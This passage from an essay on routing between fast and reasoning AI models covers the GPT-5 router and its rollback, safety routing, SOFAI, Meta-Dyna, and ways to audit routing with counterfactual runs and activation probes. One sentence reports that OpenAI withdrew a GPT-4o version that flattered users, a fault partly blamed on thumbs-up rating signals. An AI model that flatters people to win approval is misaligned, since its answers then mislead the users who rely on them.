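Yang Li (2025) added a stronger baseline, k-nearest neighbours, in *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing*. The method converts a query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the most similar past queries. It then predicts that each model will do as well on the new query as it did on those. If the fast model was right on 12 of the 20 most similar queries and the thinking model on 17, the predicted gain from using the thinking model is 25 percentage points. The routing itself doesn't require training a neural network.

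Li compared this simple lookup with more complex learned routers on instruction-following, question-answering and reasoning tasks, and on tasks with images. When he tuned it well, the lookup matched the learned routers and often beat them. He explains that similar queries tend to suit the same models. His results are a reason to be sceptical when a company presents a sophisticated router without comparing it with a lookup. They don't show that a lookup would work as well in a chat product, where the meaning of a short message like "are you sure?" depends on the whole conversation.

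### The GPT-5 router

The best-known router is the one OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder problems, and a router that chooses between them in real time. OpenAI described the fast model, gpt-5-main, as the successor to GPT-4o and the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as the successor to o3. Developers could call the reasoning model directly through OpenAI's programming interface.

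The router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needed tools, and the user's explicit intent. OpenAI gives an example only for intent, a user writing "think hard about this". This lets users overrule the router in plain words. Complexity is harder to interpret because the router has to estimate it from the text.

Once a user reached a usage limit, a mini version of each model took over. The models differed in what they knew as well as in how long they thought. OpenAI tested several of them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access:

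| Model | Correct | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The remainder is presumably questions the model declined to answer. On this test, sending a question to the fast model instead of the thinking model lowered the chance of a correct answer by nine points, while falling back from the thinking model to its mini version lowered it by 33. ChatGPT can normally search the web, which should narrow these gaps. But for someone over the limit, the fallback could affect accuracy more than the router's choice of model.

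OpenAI did not disclose what kind of model the router was, how it weighed the four inputs, where it set its threshold, how often it chose each model or how often it chose badly. The GPT-5 system card mainly evaluates the fast and thinking models separately, but ChatGPT users' results also depended on the router, for which OpenAI published no score.

### What the training signals measure

OpenAI trained the router continuously on what it called real signals: when users switched models, how often they preferred each response, and measured correctness. Only measured correctness directly reflects whether an answer was right.

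A switch can be good evidence. If someone gets a poor answer from the fast model and immediately selects the thinking model, the router probably chose wrongly. But people also switch because they dislike an answer's tone or want a second opinion, and at launch only paying users had a menu for choosing models. The larger problem is that people switch only after errors they notice, and they notice some kinds of error much more often than others. Suppose the fast model answers 1,000 questions about code and 1,000 about history:

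| Topic | Wrong answers | Wrong, and the user switches | Right, but the user switches | Answers followed by a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 80 | 10 | 9% |
| History | 100 | 5 | 10 | 1.5% |

The fast model is wrong 10% of the time on both code and history. Faulty code usually fails when someone runs it, but a wrong date in a fluent paragraph looks correct. A router that learned only from switches would count the 95 history errors that led to no switch as successes, so it would leave history with the fast model and send more code to the thinking model.

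OpenAI's system card contains some evidence that people miss errors. OpenAI graded factual accuracy using a language model with web access, and had people check the grader's judgements. The people and the grader agreed 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more real errors. Those people were checking facts on purpose, so an ordinary user who wants a quick answer probably misses more.

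Preference has a different weakness, because people can prefer an answer for being fast, friendly or flattering. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and partly blamed a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In January 2026, it shortened the thinking time of two ChatGPT settings because it had seen that users preferred faster responses, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). That may be a sensible trade for many questions, but the preference doesn't show whether the faster answers were as accurate.

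Measured correctness could compensate for these weaknesses, but only on questions whose answers can be checked. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it can't easily check advice on a difficult conversation with a landlord. OpenAI did not explain how it measured correctness for the router or how much weight it gave this signal compared with the other two. If checkable questions supplied most of the correctness data, the router would have learned most about accuracy in mathematics and code, where users were also most likely to notice mistakes.

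### The launch

OpenAI removed its older models from ChatGPT when it introduced the router. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5. Old conversations with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5, and those with o3 opened in GPT-5 Thinking.

Users objected strongly. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that some had lost a model they treated as a therapist, friend or romantic partner, and that developers complained of worse performance. Many had assumed GPT-5 was a single new model. When they learned it was several, some suspected OpenAI of using the single name to hide cheaper answers. Anand Chowdhary, co-founder of an AI sales company, told Goldman that routing "feels like magic" when it works and "feels broken" when it doesn't.

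Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the day after GPT-5's launch that the router, which he called the "autoswitcher", had been out of action for part of the previous day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He also promised to make it clearer which model was answering and to change the router's "decision boundary", which suggests that it used some kind of threshold.

The backlash is therefore weak evidence about how well a working router chooses, because people were reacting to a fault, the loss of familiar models and a release that some found disappointing. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman that users were upset because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4. The backlash is better evidence that people want to know which model they are using, since much of the suspicion came from not knowing.

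OpenAI responded within days, and by August 12 users could choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking. GPT-4o was also back for all paying users. Plus subscribers could send GPT-5 Thinking 3,000 messages a week before being switched to its mini version. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* pointed out that a product can only move the complexity of choosing, not remove it. Users had to take over whenever the router failed, and they had more options to understand than before.

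The router also appears to have given people a reasoning model when they would not have chosen one themselves. On August 10, Altman wrote that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Curiosity about a new product may explain some of the rise, but free users had rarely chosen reasoning when they had to select it manually.

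### From automatic routing to a slider

OpenAI's release notes show how automatic selection changed over the next year:

| Date | Change in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | The router becomes the default for all logged-in users |
| August 12, 2025 | Users can choose Auto, Fast or Thinking |
| November 12, 2025 | GPT-5.1 Auto keeps routing, and the fast model can do some light reasoning itself |
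| December 11, 2025 | Automatic switching to reasoning ends for the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan |
| March 17, 2026 | For paid plans above Go, Auto becomes a setting in the model menu |
| August 6, 2026 | Plus and Pro subscribers get a slider for the amount of thinking |
| September 14, 2026 | Automatic switching from Instant to Thinking ends for Plus and Pro |

According to OpenAI's December 11 release note, free users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default but could still select Thinking from a menu. A WIRED report first drew attention to the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relayed that report and put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

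OpenAI said it made the change "to maximize choice". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed it to cost. Choice alone is not a convincing reason, because OpenAI could have kept Auto alongside the manual option, as it did for paying users at the time. Lower costs and faster answers both fit the change, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered. Many users probably got answers with less reasoning as a result. If fewer than one free user in a hundred selected reasoning on a typical day before the router, a menu option was unlikely to replace the router.

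OpenAI kept the router nine months longer for Plus and Pro subscribers. By the time it retired the router, it had also combined the fast and thinking models, a year after the original system card announced a plan to do so "in the near future". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that one model now produced both instant answers and deeper reasoning for these subscribers. OpenAI wanted longer thinking to feel like the same model taking extra time, without a change of tone or style.

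Combining the models removed the need to choose between them, but the user or the system still had to decide how much the combined model would think. OpenAI lets users make most of that choice with the slider. It has not published a comparison of answers with and without automatic switching, so its move away from routing doesn't show that the router chose badly.

By late 2026, automatic reasoning remained available mainly in workplace accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* describes a "Higher intelligence" setting that lets ChatGPT add reasoning when a user has selected Instant. This can use up the user's reasoning allowance even though the menu still shows Instant. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Plus subscribers on the consumer side could choose Instant, Medium or High, and Pro subscribers could also choose higher levels. Free users had a cheaper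 model, Luna, and a "Think" button for harder questions.

ChatGPT still made some choices automatically. It switched subscribers on the $200 Pro plan to GPT-5.6 with medium thinking when they reached their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, the most powerful option. That rule depends on past usage, not on the difficulty of the next question. ChatGPT also had a route faster than Instant. Since April 2026, "Fast answers" had answered common factual questions when ChatGPT had "a high-confidence answer ready" and the question didn't call for a personal reply. This is a confidence threshold like the ones in early exit, although OpenAI did not publish the threshold or the error rate. Users could turn the feature off.

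### Sensitive conversations

OpenAI also used routing for safety, with little regard to cost or difficulty. In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes replaced GPT-4o with another model mid-conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. When a conversation became sensitive or emotional, the system could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. The system chose a model separately for each message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

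On October 3, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send messages showing signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant instead of the thinking model, so that people got help sooner. It had updated Instant with guidance from mental health experts and reported that Instant now handled these messages as well as the thinking model did. A routing rule can therefore become outdated when one of the models improves.

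Safety routing can also override the model a user chose. There is a good argument for this when someone is in acute distress, because they may be unable to compare models and a slow or careless reply could do harm. But the router might also switch models for someone who is merely sad, or who is writing a sad story, and they would learn about it only by asking. Neither Turley's statement nor the October update gives a rate for such mistakes. When OpenAI retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro in September 2026, it kept the right to switch models for safety.

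### A router with visible settings

Microsoft sells a router to developers through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. It works on the same principle as the GPT-5 router, since a trained language model reads each prompt and selects another model to answer it. The main difference is in what the customer can see and control. According to Microsoft's documentation from late 2025, the developer can restrict the list of models and choose among three modes:

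- Quality mode picks the model with the best predicted answer, whatever it costs.
- Balanced mode picks the cheapest model whose predicted quality is within about 1–2% of the best.
- Cost mode widens that margin to about 5–6%.

Suppose the router predicts quality scores of 90, 89 and 85.5 for three models that cost 10, 4 and 1 cents. Quality mode picks the first. Balanced mode picks the second, which scores about 1% below the best, and cost mode picks the third, which scores 5% below the best. Each response includes the name of the model that wrote it, so a developer can record the router's choices and compare them with the results.

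These margins apply to predicted quality. If the router overestimates the cheapest model on legal questions, quality on those questions can drop by much more than 6% in cost mode. A developer with a set of test questions can discover this and change the mode. ChatGPT users never had an equivalent setting for the GPT-5 router, and few would have had the time or data to test one.

### Router, user or one adaptive model?

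A cheap, accurate router saves money when many queries are easy, and people with easy questions get their answers sooner. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, told Goldman that routing also lets a company upgrade one model in the system without retraining the rest.

Routing also spares users a choice that many don't want to make. Altman called the old list of models a "very confusing mess", and his usage figures suggest that most free users kept the default. A user who has never compared the models has little basis for choosing, whereas the router can learn from millions of conversations which kinds of question benefit from thinking.

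However, users know things that aren't in the prompt. "How much ibuprofen can a child take?" might be a quiz question or come from a parent holding the bottle, and V in the threshold rule is much larger for the parent. Users also know how long they can wait. Some may care about computing use too, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT just made it easier to pick the right model* pointed out that Instant uses less processing power. A default router with a visible override could combine the router's information with the user's. ChatGPT's Auto setting was close to this for paying users, although OpenAI never published enough about it to show how well the combination worked.

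Consistency is the main argument for one adaptive model. A routed conversation can change style from one message to the next, or contradict itself. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman he suspected that GPT-5 sent parts of a single query to different models, although he could not confirm it. One model that varies its own thinking avoids switching between models. It can also detect halfway through an answer that a problem is harder than it looked, whereas a predictive router chooses a model before the answer begins.

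Even when a large model can answer without thinking, sending easy questions to a smaller model can save money because the smaller model costs less per token. OpenAI still used models of different sizes in late 2026, and a ChatGPT user's subscription largely determined which ones they could use. That arrangement is simple and predictable, but a free user's hard question goes to a weaker model than a subscriber's easy question.

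GPT-6, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in October 2026, can begin an answer while it continues to think or use tools, and add findings later. This makes the choice between fast and deliberate processing less strict, because the user gets something to read immediately without giving up the deeper reasoning. But the first part of the answer is based on less thinking than the rest, so someone who stops reading early may miss a later correction.

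## How far does the comparison between brains and AI systems hold?

A router that sends a difficult question to a thinking model has much the same task as a brain that suppresses a habit in order to plan, but the mechanisms differ on five points. In this table, the brain column follows the model of Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty:

| | Brain | Early exit | Reasoning model | Predictive router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
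| Signal | Recent prediction errors | Current confidence | Features that training has linked to useful reasoning | Predicted difficulty or benefit |
| Timing | Before each choice | Between layers | At any token | Before the answer |
| Blend or select | Blends | Usually selects | Selects | Selects |
| Feedback after the choice | The outcome of every choice | Usually none | Correct answers, during training only | Partial, such as users switching models |
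| Who bears the cost | The person or animal | Operator and user | Operator and user | Operator and user |

How early a system can choose between fast and deliberate processing depends largely on the signal it uses. A record of past errors is available before the next problem arrives, but a network's confidence can be measured only after the network has started computing.

### An agent with two learners

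*Prefrontal meta-control incorporating mental simulation enhances the adaptivity of reinforcement learning agents* (Kim and Lee, 2025) presents Meta-Dyna, an agent that closely copies the reliability model. (These are not the Kim and Lee of the brain-imaging studies.) Meta-Dyna extends Dyna-Q, an older method in which an agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to simulate extra experience. Dyna-Q learns a single set of action values from both real and simulated experience. Meta-Dyna keeps two sets, a model-free one learned from real experience and a model-based one learned from simulations.

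The arbitrator then blends the two sets according to the learners' reliability, as in Lee and colleagues' model.

Kim and Lee also built a version with neural networks, which follows the brain model less closely. It calculates the state prediction error from the mean and spread of the states it predicts, so the signal measures uncertainty about the next state rather than surprise at the state that occurred. It also blends the two networks' weights, which generally gives a different result from blending their outputs.

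One test was a version of Lee and colleagues' task with coloured tokens, in which the goal and the transition probabilities kept changing. Another was a version of the video game Pong in which each episode ended after one point. At times the paddle and ball moved unpredictably, or the agent had to hit the ball with a particular quarter of the paddle. Average rewards were:

| Task | Meta-Dyna | Dyna-Q | Model-free agent |
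|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, with tables of values | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Tokens, with neural networks | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Pong | −0.091 | −0.132 | −0.782 |

In Pong, Dyna-Q achieved 94% of Meta-Dyna's improvement over the model-free agent, so most of the benefit came from having a model at all. Dyna-Q did not reach the best performance even with 100 simulations per update, while Meta-Dyna reached it with 20. However, Meta-Dyna differs from Dyna-Q both in separating the learners and in adjusting the weight between them. Testing an agent with separate learners and a fixed weight would show how much the arbitration contributes.

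In a third task, the agents moved around a grid whose starting points and rewards changed. Meta-Dyna beat Dyna-Q, but another agent that combined model-based and model-free learning beat Meta-Dyna in every phase. Kim and Lee attribute this to errors in Meta-Dyna's approximate model, since the other agent calculated the transition probabilities directly.

The Meta-Dyna study did not measure how much computation any agent used. Meta-Dyna trains both of its learners all the time, so its arbitrator can help it adapt but can't save computation by leaving one idle.

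### SOFAI

The SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI) architecture, which Booch, Rossi and colleagues introduced in 2021, is inspired by psychology. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues (2025) aim to simulate the interaction between fast and slow thinking, not the physiology of the brain. A fast solver always runs first, using past experience to produce an answer and a confidence estimate. A separate metacognitive agent then accepts the answer or calls a slow solver, which reasons about the problem. The agent can make this choice at every step or once for a whole sequence, according to Rossi (2021) in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*.

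Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, tested SOFAI on finding routes through a grid with hidden penalties. The arbitrator begins with a quick check. It accepts the fast solver's move if the route has earned about as much as usual so far and the solver seems trustworthy. Trust is the lower of two numbers, the solver's confidence and the share of its past moves that broke no rule. If the move fails this check, the arbitrator weighs benefit against time, and in simplified form its rule is:

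use the slow solver if expected gain in reward ≥ (expected time ÷ time left) − reflection

SOFAI sets the reflection term by reviewing its past choices. In the version Fabiano and colleagues describe, it stops after every 25 routes and rebuilds the most recent fifth of its stored routes with the slow solver, starting each from the first fast move. It increases the term if the slow solver would have done better. Suppose the slow solver would add 0.15 to the rescaled reward and use 20% of the remaining time. SOFAI would keep the fast move if the reflection term were 0, but call the slow solver if it were 0.1.

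When the fast solver always chose the move with the best past results, SOFAI averaged a score of −156 and a time of 100 milliseconds per route. The slow solver alone averaged −208 in 236 milliseconds, and the fast solver alone averaged −622 in 26 milliseconds. After about 150 routes, SOFAI used the fast solver for most of its moves, much as a rat's lever pressing becomes habitual with training.

However, SOFAI's advantage in reward disappeared in another set of tests with fewer forbidden moves. The slow solver alone earned −40 in these tests. With its standard settings, SOFAI earned less than that, from −104 to −430, when it used four of the five versions of the fast solver. With the remaining version, it earned about the same reward as the slow solver (−38) in a fifth of the time. SOFAI can therefore save time, but it doesn't reliably make better choices than its slow solver.

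Fabiano and colleagues also used SOFAI to combine a language model trained to write plans with traditional planning programs. With a planner called Fast Downward, SOFAI solved 84% of problems in an average of 8.7 seconds, compared with 76% in 17.1 seconds for the planner alone. With another planner, LPG, SOFAI solved every problem in an average of 2.4 seconds, but LPG alone also solved every problem and took only 0.7 seconds. The language model, which was meant to be the fast component, took 2.2 seconds by itself, about three times as long as LPG. However, SOFAI found the shortest plan more often than LPG alone (76% of the time, compared with 46%).

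The original SOFAI only chose between solvers. *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (2024) describes a later version in which the arbitrator can also give the fast solver feedback on its errors and let it try again. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to two language models with 8 billion parameters each. Granite 3.3, with thinking off, made up to 15 attempts, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 took over if they failed.

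One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. On networks of 25 points, the combined system solved 42% of problems and the reasoning model alone solved 2%. The combined system also repaired 70% of faulty Python programs and 73% of faulty C++ programs, compared with 37% and 40% for the reasoning model.

These gains depend on an exact checker. A program can count the clashes in a colouring, and for the faulty code, the arbitrator ran the hidden tests that defined success. The reasoning model got no such feedback when it worked alone. Giving it the same number of checked attempts would show whether the improvement came from combining two models or from checking and retrying.

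### Training with the value of computation

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths trained models with a score that penalises every token of reasoning. To see what the penalty adds, they compared their method with STaR, which trains a model on reasoning that led to correct answers, however long it was. The model with 8 billion parameters used 32% fewer tokens after their training than after STaR, and the model with 3 billion used 23% fewer. Accuracy was 1.6 and 2.7 points higher, respectively, but these differences are within the margin of error.

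A model could achieve these savings by reasoning less about everything, which would not be better arbitration. De Sabbata and colleagues therefore compared easy questions, which a model could answer correctly without reasoning, with hard ones, which it could not:

| Model and training | Tokens, hard | Tokens, easy | Reduction on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, STaR | 195 | 128 | 34% |
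| 3 billion, value of computation | 145 | 72 | 50% |
| 8 billion, STaR | 202 | 130 | 36% |
| 8 billion, value of computation | 139 | 89 | 36% |

The smaller model became better at reserving its reasoning for hard questions. The larger model shortened its reasoning by about the same proportion on easy and hard questions, so the reduction is not evidence that it became better at choosing when to deliberate.

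### When uncertainty favours fear

SOFAI responds to doubts about its fast solver by considering the slow one. Animals can also respond to uncertainty by withdrawing. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, describe a model in which an instrumental system learns which actions earn rewards, while a Pavlovian fear system produces cautious withdrawal. The influence of the fear system depends on "associability", a running average of the size of recent prediction errors:

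new associability = old associability + η × (size of prediction error − old associability)

Suppose η is 0.5 and associability starts at 0.2. An unexpected injury with a prediction error of 1 raises associability to 0.6, and two perfectly predicted outcomes then lower it to 0.15. The animal is cautious while outcomes are surprising, and the instrumental system regains control as outcomes become predictable.

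Lee and colleagues' arbitrator uses a similar signal, but large reward prediction errors shift its control towards planning, whereas in the fear model large errors shift control towards a hard-wired response. SOFAI also has a setting for caution that makes it deliberate more. Raising this setting from its lowest to its highest value increased the slow solver's share of moves from 22% to 34% and reduced broken rules from 1.75 to 0.94 per route.

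An animal that withdraws out of fear avoids harm but takes longer to collect rewards, which Mahajan and Seymour call the safety-efficiency trade-off. If fear keeps its influence after the uncertainty has passed, it may lead to the persistent avoidance seen in people with anxiety disorders.

Engineers have tried related methods. Gehring and Precup give an agent a bonus for actions with small recent prediction errors, which steers it towards predictable situations. But an action that reliably causes damage also has small prediction errors, so predictable situations are not always safe. Wang and colleagues gave a wheeled robot separate policies for seeking reward and avoiding punishment, and found that learning to avoid "pain" early helped it reach goals in mazes later. Mahajan and Seymour expect reliability-based arbitration to improve such pairs of controllers, but this has not yet been demonstrated.

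### Where the analogy fails

Model-free and model-based control are different learning algorithms that store different information, which is why outcome devaluation can distinguish them. A language model's direct and reasoned answers, however, often come from the same weights. If a prompt mentions that a shop has closed, the model can use that fact with or without written reasoning, so a sudden change in the facts doesn't distinguish the two modes the way it distinguishes habit from planning. A false belief stored in the weights can also make both answers wrong, so the arbitrator can't treat the two modes as independent sources. This objection is weaker when a router chooses between separately trained models, or when SOFAI pairs a language model with a planning program.

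Feedback is a larger problem for routers. In the reliability model, both systems make predictions on every trial, whichever has more control, so a single outcome can test both. When a router selects the fast model, the thinking model produces nothing to test. The router may never receive feedback on whether the fast answer was right either, because much of its feedback depends on users noticing mistakes, as with GPT-5. SOFAI avoids this by solving old problems again, but it can compare the results only because the grid gives every route a score.

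Recent errors also help only if the next problem resembles the last few. A rat presses the same lever repeatedly, whereas one query to a router may come from a lawyer and the next from a child doing homework. A router could keep separate records for different kinds of query, but it would still need to know which answers were right.

### The same optimisation problem

Defenders of the comparison can accept these differences but argue that brains and AI systems still face the same optimisation problem. *Learning to select computations* describes this problem as balancing better decisions against the computation they require, without reference to neurons or tokens. De Sabbata and colleagues note that researchers have used the theory of this trade-off to explain how people allocate mental effort.

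This reply justifies judging people and machines by the same standard. Both should deliberate more when the stakes rise, provided that deliberation improves the choice, and less when it takes more time or other resources. The reply also gives engineers reason to test designs based on brain mechanisms.

The comparison between brains and AI systems doesn't justify conclusions about the brain's mechanisms. Russell's Othello program weighs the benefit of more computation against the time it takes, but its success is not evidence that the prefrontal cortex does the same. Meta-Dyna shows that reliability-based arbitration can work in an artificial agent, which is only weak evidence that brains use it.

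The same caution applies to using evidence about brains to justify AI designs. Fabiano and colleagues cite brain imaging to support keeping SOFAI's arbitrator separate from its solvers. Their engineering argument is stronger, because a separate arbitrator lets developers add or remove a solver without changing the others.

Even when the formula is the same, its terms may refer to different people's interests. A person who plans uses their own time and effort and experiences the result. With a commercial router, the company pays for the computation, while the user waits and suffers most of the harm from a wrong answer. Suppose thinking costs the company 4 cents more and prevents an error one time in ten. If an error costs the user $1 and the company 5 cents in lost business, thinking is worth an average of 10 cents to the user and half a cent to the company. A router that maximises the company's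 return would choose the fast answer, although the user would gain more from thinking than the 4 cents it costs.

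## How can the choice itself be inspected and audited?

When a routed system gives a wrong answer, the user can't tell whether the router chose the wrong model or the right model made a mistake. The company can't tell either if it looks only at overall accuracy. To tell the two faults apart, an auditor needs to know how the other model would have answered.

### Running the same queries through both routes

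Suppose a system receives 1,000 queries, of which 200 are hard. The fast model and the thinking model each solve 95% of the easy ones. On the hard ones, the fast model solves 30% and the thinking model 85%. A router sends 150 hard queries and 100 easy ones to the thinking model. The expected numbers of correct answers are:

| Policy | Queries sent to thinking | Easy, correct | Hard, correct | Total correct |
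|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0 | 760 | 60 | 820 |
| Random, at the router's rate | 250 | 760 | 87.5 | 847.5 |
| Router | 250 | 760 | 142.5 | 902.5 |
| Always thinking | 1,000 | 760 | 170 | 930 |

With the router, the system gets 97.5 answers wrong. It would still get 70 wrong if it used thinking for every query, so those errors come from the answering models. The other 27.5 come from the 50 hard queries that the router left with the fast model. Sending 100 easy queries to thinking wasted computation without changing accuracy.

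None of this is visible from the total alone. A system with a perfect router and a weaker thinking model, one that solved only 71.25% of hard queries, would also get 902.5 right. To improve, it would need a better model rather than the better router that the first system needs.

Ordinary logs can be misleading because they contain only the answer from the route the router chose. In this example, the fast model is right on 90.7% of the queries it receives and the thinking model on 89.0%. The thinking model scores lower only because it gets most of the hard queries, but someone who compared the two figures might conclude that thinking is useless.

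The audit therefore has to run the same queries through both routes. *A²FM* (2025), which describes a model that chooses between answering instantly, reasoning and using tools, separates the policy that selects a mode from the policy that produces the answer. For two routes, the same separation gives:

expected accuracy = average over queries of [ r × T + (1 − r) × F ]

Here r is the probability that the router sends a query to the thinking model, and T and F are the probabilities that the thinking model and the fast model, respectively, answer it correctly. An audit measures T and F for every query, whichever model the router chose. Sending a query to the fast model lowers the chance of a correct answer by T − F.

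One attempt by each model is not enough to show whether a single query was routed correctly. If both models have a 50% chance of solving it, a quarter of the time the thinking model will succeed and the fast model will fail, which looks like a routing error even though thinking has no advantage. An auditor can repeat each query several times, or average the difference between the thinking and fast models' results (T − F) over many queries, so that chance differences cancel out.

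Routing should also be compared with a random mixture of the least and most thinking that uses the same number of tokens. In the tests by Ning and colleagues, the untrained routing step scored 29.2% on gpt-oss-20B, which was better than the 24.5% for the least thinking but slightly worse than the random mixture, which would have scored about 29.7%. Routing was also slightly worse than the random mixture on Seed-OSS (39.2% compared with 39.6%), but it was better on DeepSeek-V3.1 (68.9% compared with 66.2%).

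A good average can also hide a large failure. In the invented example, all 50 of the missed hard queries could concern the same subject, such as law:

| Queries | Number | Hard | Hard, sent to thinking | Accuracy with router | Accuracy if always thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 100 | 50 | 0 | 62.5% | 90.0% |
| Everything else | 900 | 150 | 150 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 90.3% | 93.0% |

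The router reduces overall accuracy by less than three percentage points, but it reduces accuracy on legal questions by 27.5 points. A router could also be much less accurate for one group of users, for instance if it treats short, plain sentences as a sign of an easy question and people writing in a second language tend to write that way. An audit has to report results by subject and user group to find such failures.

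### Reading the choice from a model's activations

Auditors with access to a model's internals can look for the information behind a choice. A linear probe tries to read a property of the question from the model's activations, the numbers that its layers produce:

prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h values are the activations. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit examples for which they already know the property, without changing the model. They then test the probe on new examples.

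*Self-Route* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a probe to choose between a fast model and a thinking model. The fast model first writes a short plan for solving the problem, typically 70 to 170 tokens. The probe reads the activations at the plan's last token and estimates the probability that the fast model will answer correctly. If the probability is below a threshold, the thinking model takes over. Activations from about 60% to 80% of the way through the network generally worked best.

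The probes correctly predicted whether the fast model would succeed for 81% to 84% of test questions. The precision and F1 scores that He and colleagues report for the 7-billion-parameter model imply that it could solve about 65% of those questions, so always predicting success would already have been right about 65% of the time.

A comparison with random routing is more informative. These are the results on MATH500, with the last column calculated from the published token counts:

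| Fast and thinking models | Fast alone | Thinking alone | Self-Route | Random mixture, same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 77.8% | 95.0% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 85.6% | 97.0% | 91.4% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 84.4% | 96.0% | 93.6% | 89.8% |

On this test, the probe's choices added almost nothing with the 7-billion-parameter models but nearly four points with the 32-billion-parameter models. The token counts also appear to leave out the plans, and including them would make the comparison slightly less favourable to Self-Route.

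He and colleagues emphasise that average accuracy over five tests hardly fell. For the 7-billion-parameter pair, it went from 73.3% with constant thinking to 72.7%. But accuracy on MATH500 fell by seven points, which a gain of six points on school science questions largely offset in the average.

A bad arbitrator can greatly lower accuracy even when the answering models stay the same. When a second set of probes was trained only on GSM8K, which lacks a wide range of difficulty, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 76.7% to 33.3%, or from 23 correct answers to 10. The probe had sent many more of the hard problems to the mode without thinking.

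Other researchers have looked for information about difficulty that a model computes without such training. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) trained probes on 60 models. On problems from an American mathematics competition, the probes' estimates correlated at about 0.88 with how hard people find each problem. The probes were much worse at predicting how hard the problems were for language models.

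The follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), tested whether probes could predict a model's success before it wrote anything. It measures the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Because harder questions may also contain different words or be longer, the researchers compared the probes with predictors that used only the words or only the length. Results for GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics were:

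| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Probe | Words only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The activations were more informative than the text baselines at every effort level, but their advantage shrank from 0.10 to 0.06 as effort increased. When the model can reason for longer, its success depends more on what happens during the reasoning, which may be hard to predict from the question. The activations may also contain information that a linear probe can't extract, since a small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort.

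A probe can also predict the choice itself. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a model's activations at the point where reasoning begins to predict how many tokens it would use. For models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8. They interpret this as evidence that the models plan the length of their reasoning in advance.

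The correlation alone doesn't show that the model has a plan. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a deterministic model's activations follow from its input, so a proper test must compare the probe with a predictor given only the input text. For example, geometry problems might take longer than arithmetic problems, and a probe that recognised geometry would then predict length without detecting a plan.

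### Does the model use the signal?

A signal in a language model can be readable without being used. A probe may detect a question's difficulty in one layer even though no later layer uses that information to determine how long the model thinks, just as a thermometer can show a room's temperature accurately while a timer alone controls the heating. The probe may instead be detecting something that merely accompanies difficulty, such as unusual vocabulary.

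As with brain stimulation, researchers can test whether a signal matters by changing it. One method is to remove the directions that carry the signal from the model's activations. As a control, researchers remove the same number of randomly chosen directions. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) traces this control to 2021 work on "amnesic probing". If random removal changes the behaviour just as much, the experiment has shown only that damaging the activations affects the model.

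Another method, activation steering, adds a direction instead:

new activations = old activations + λ × r

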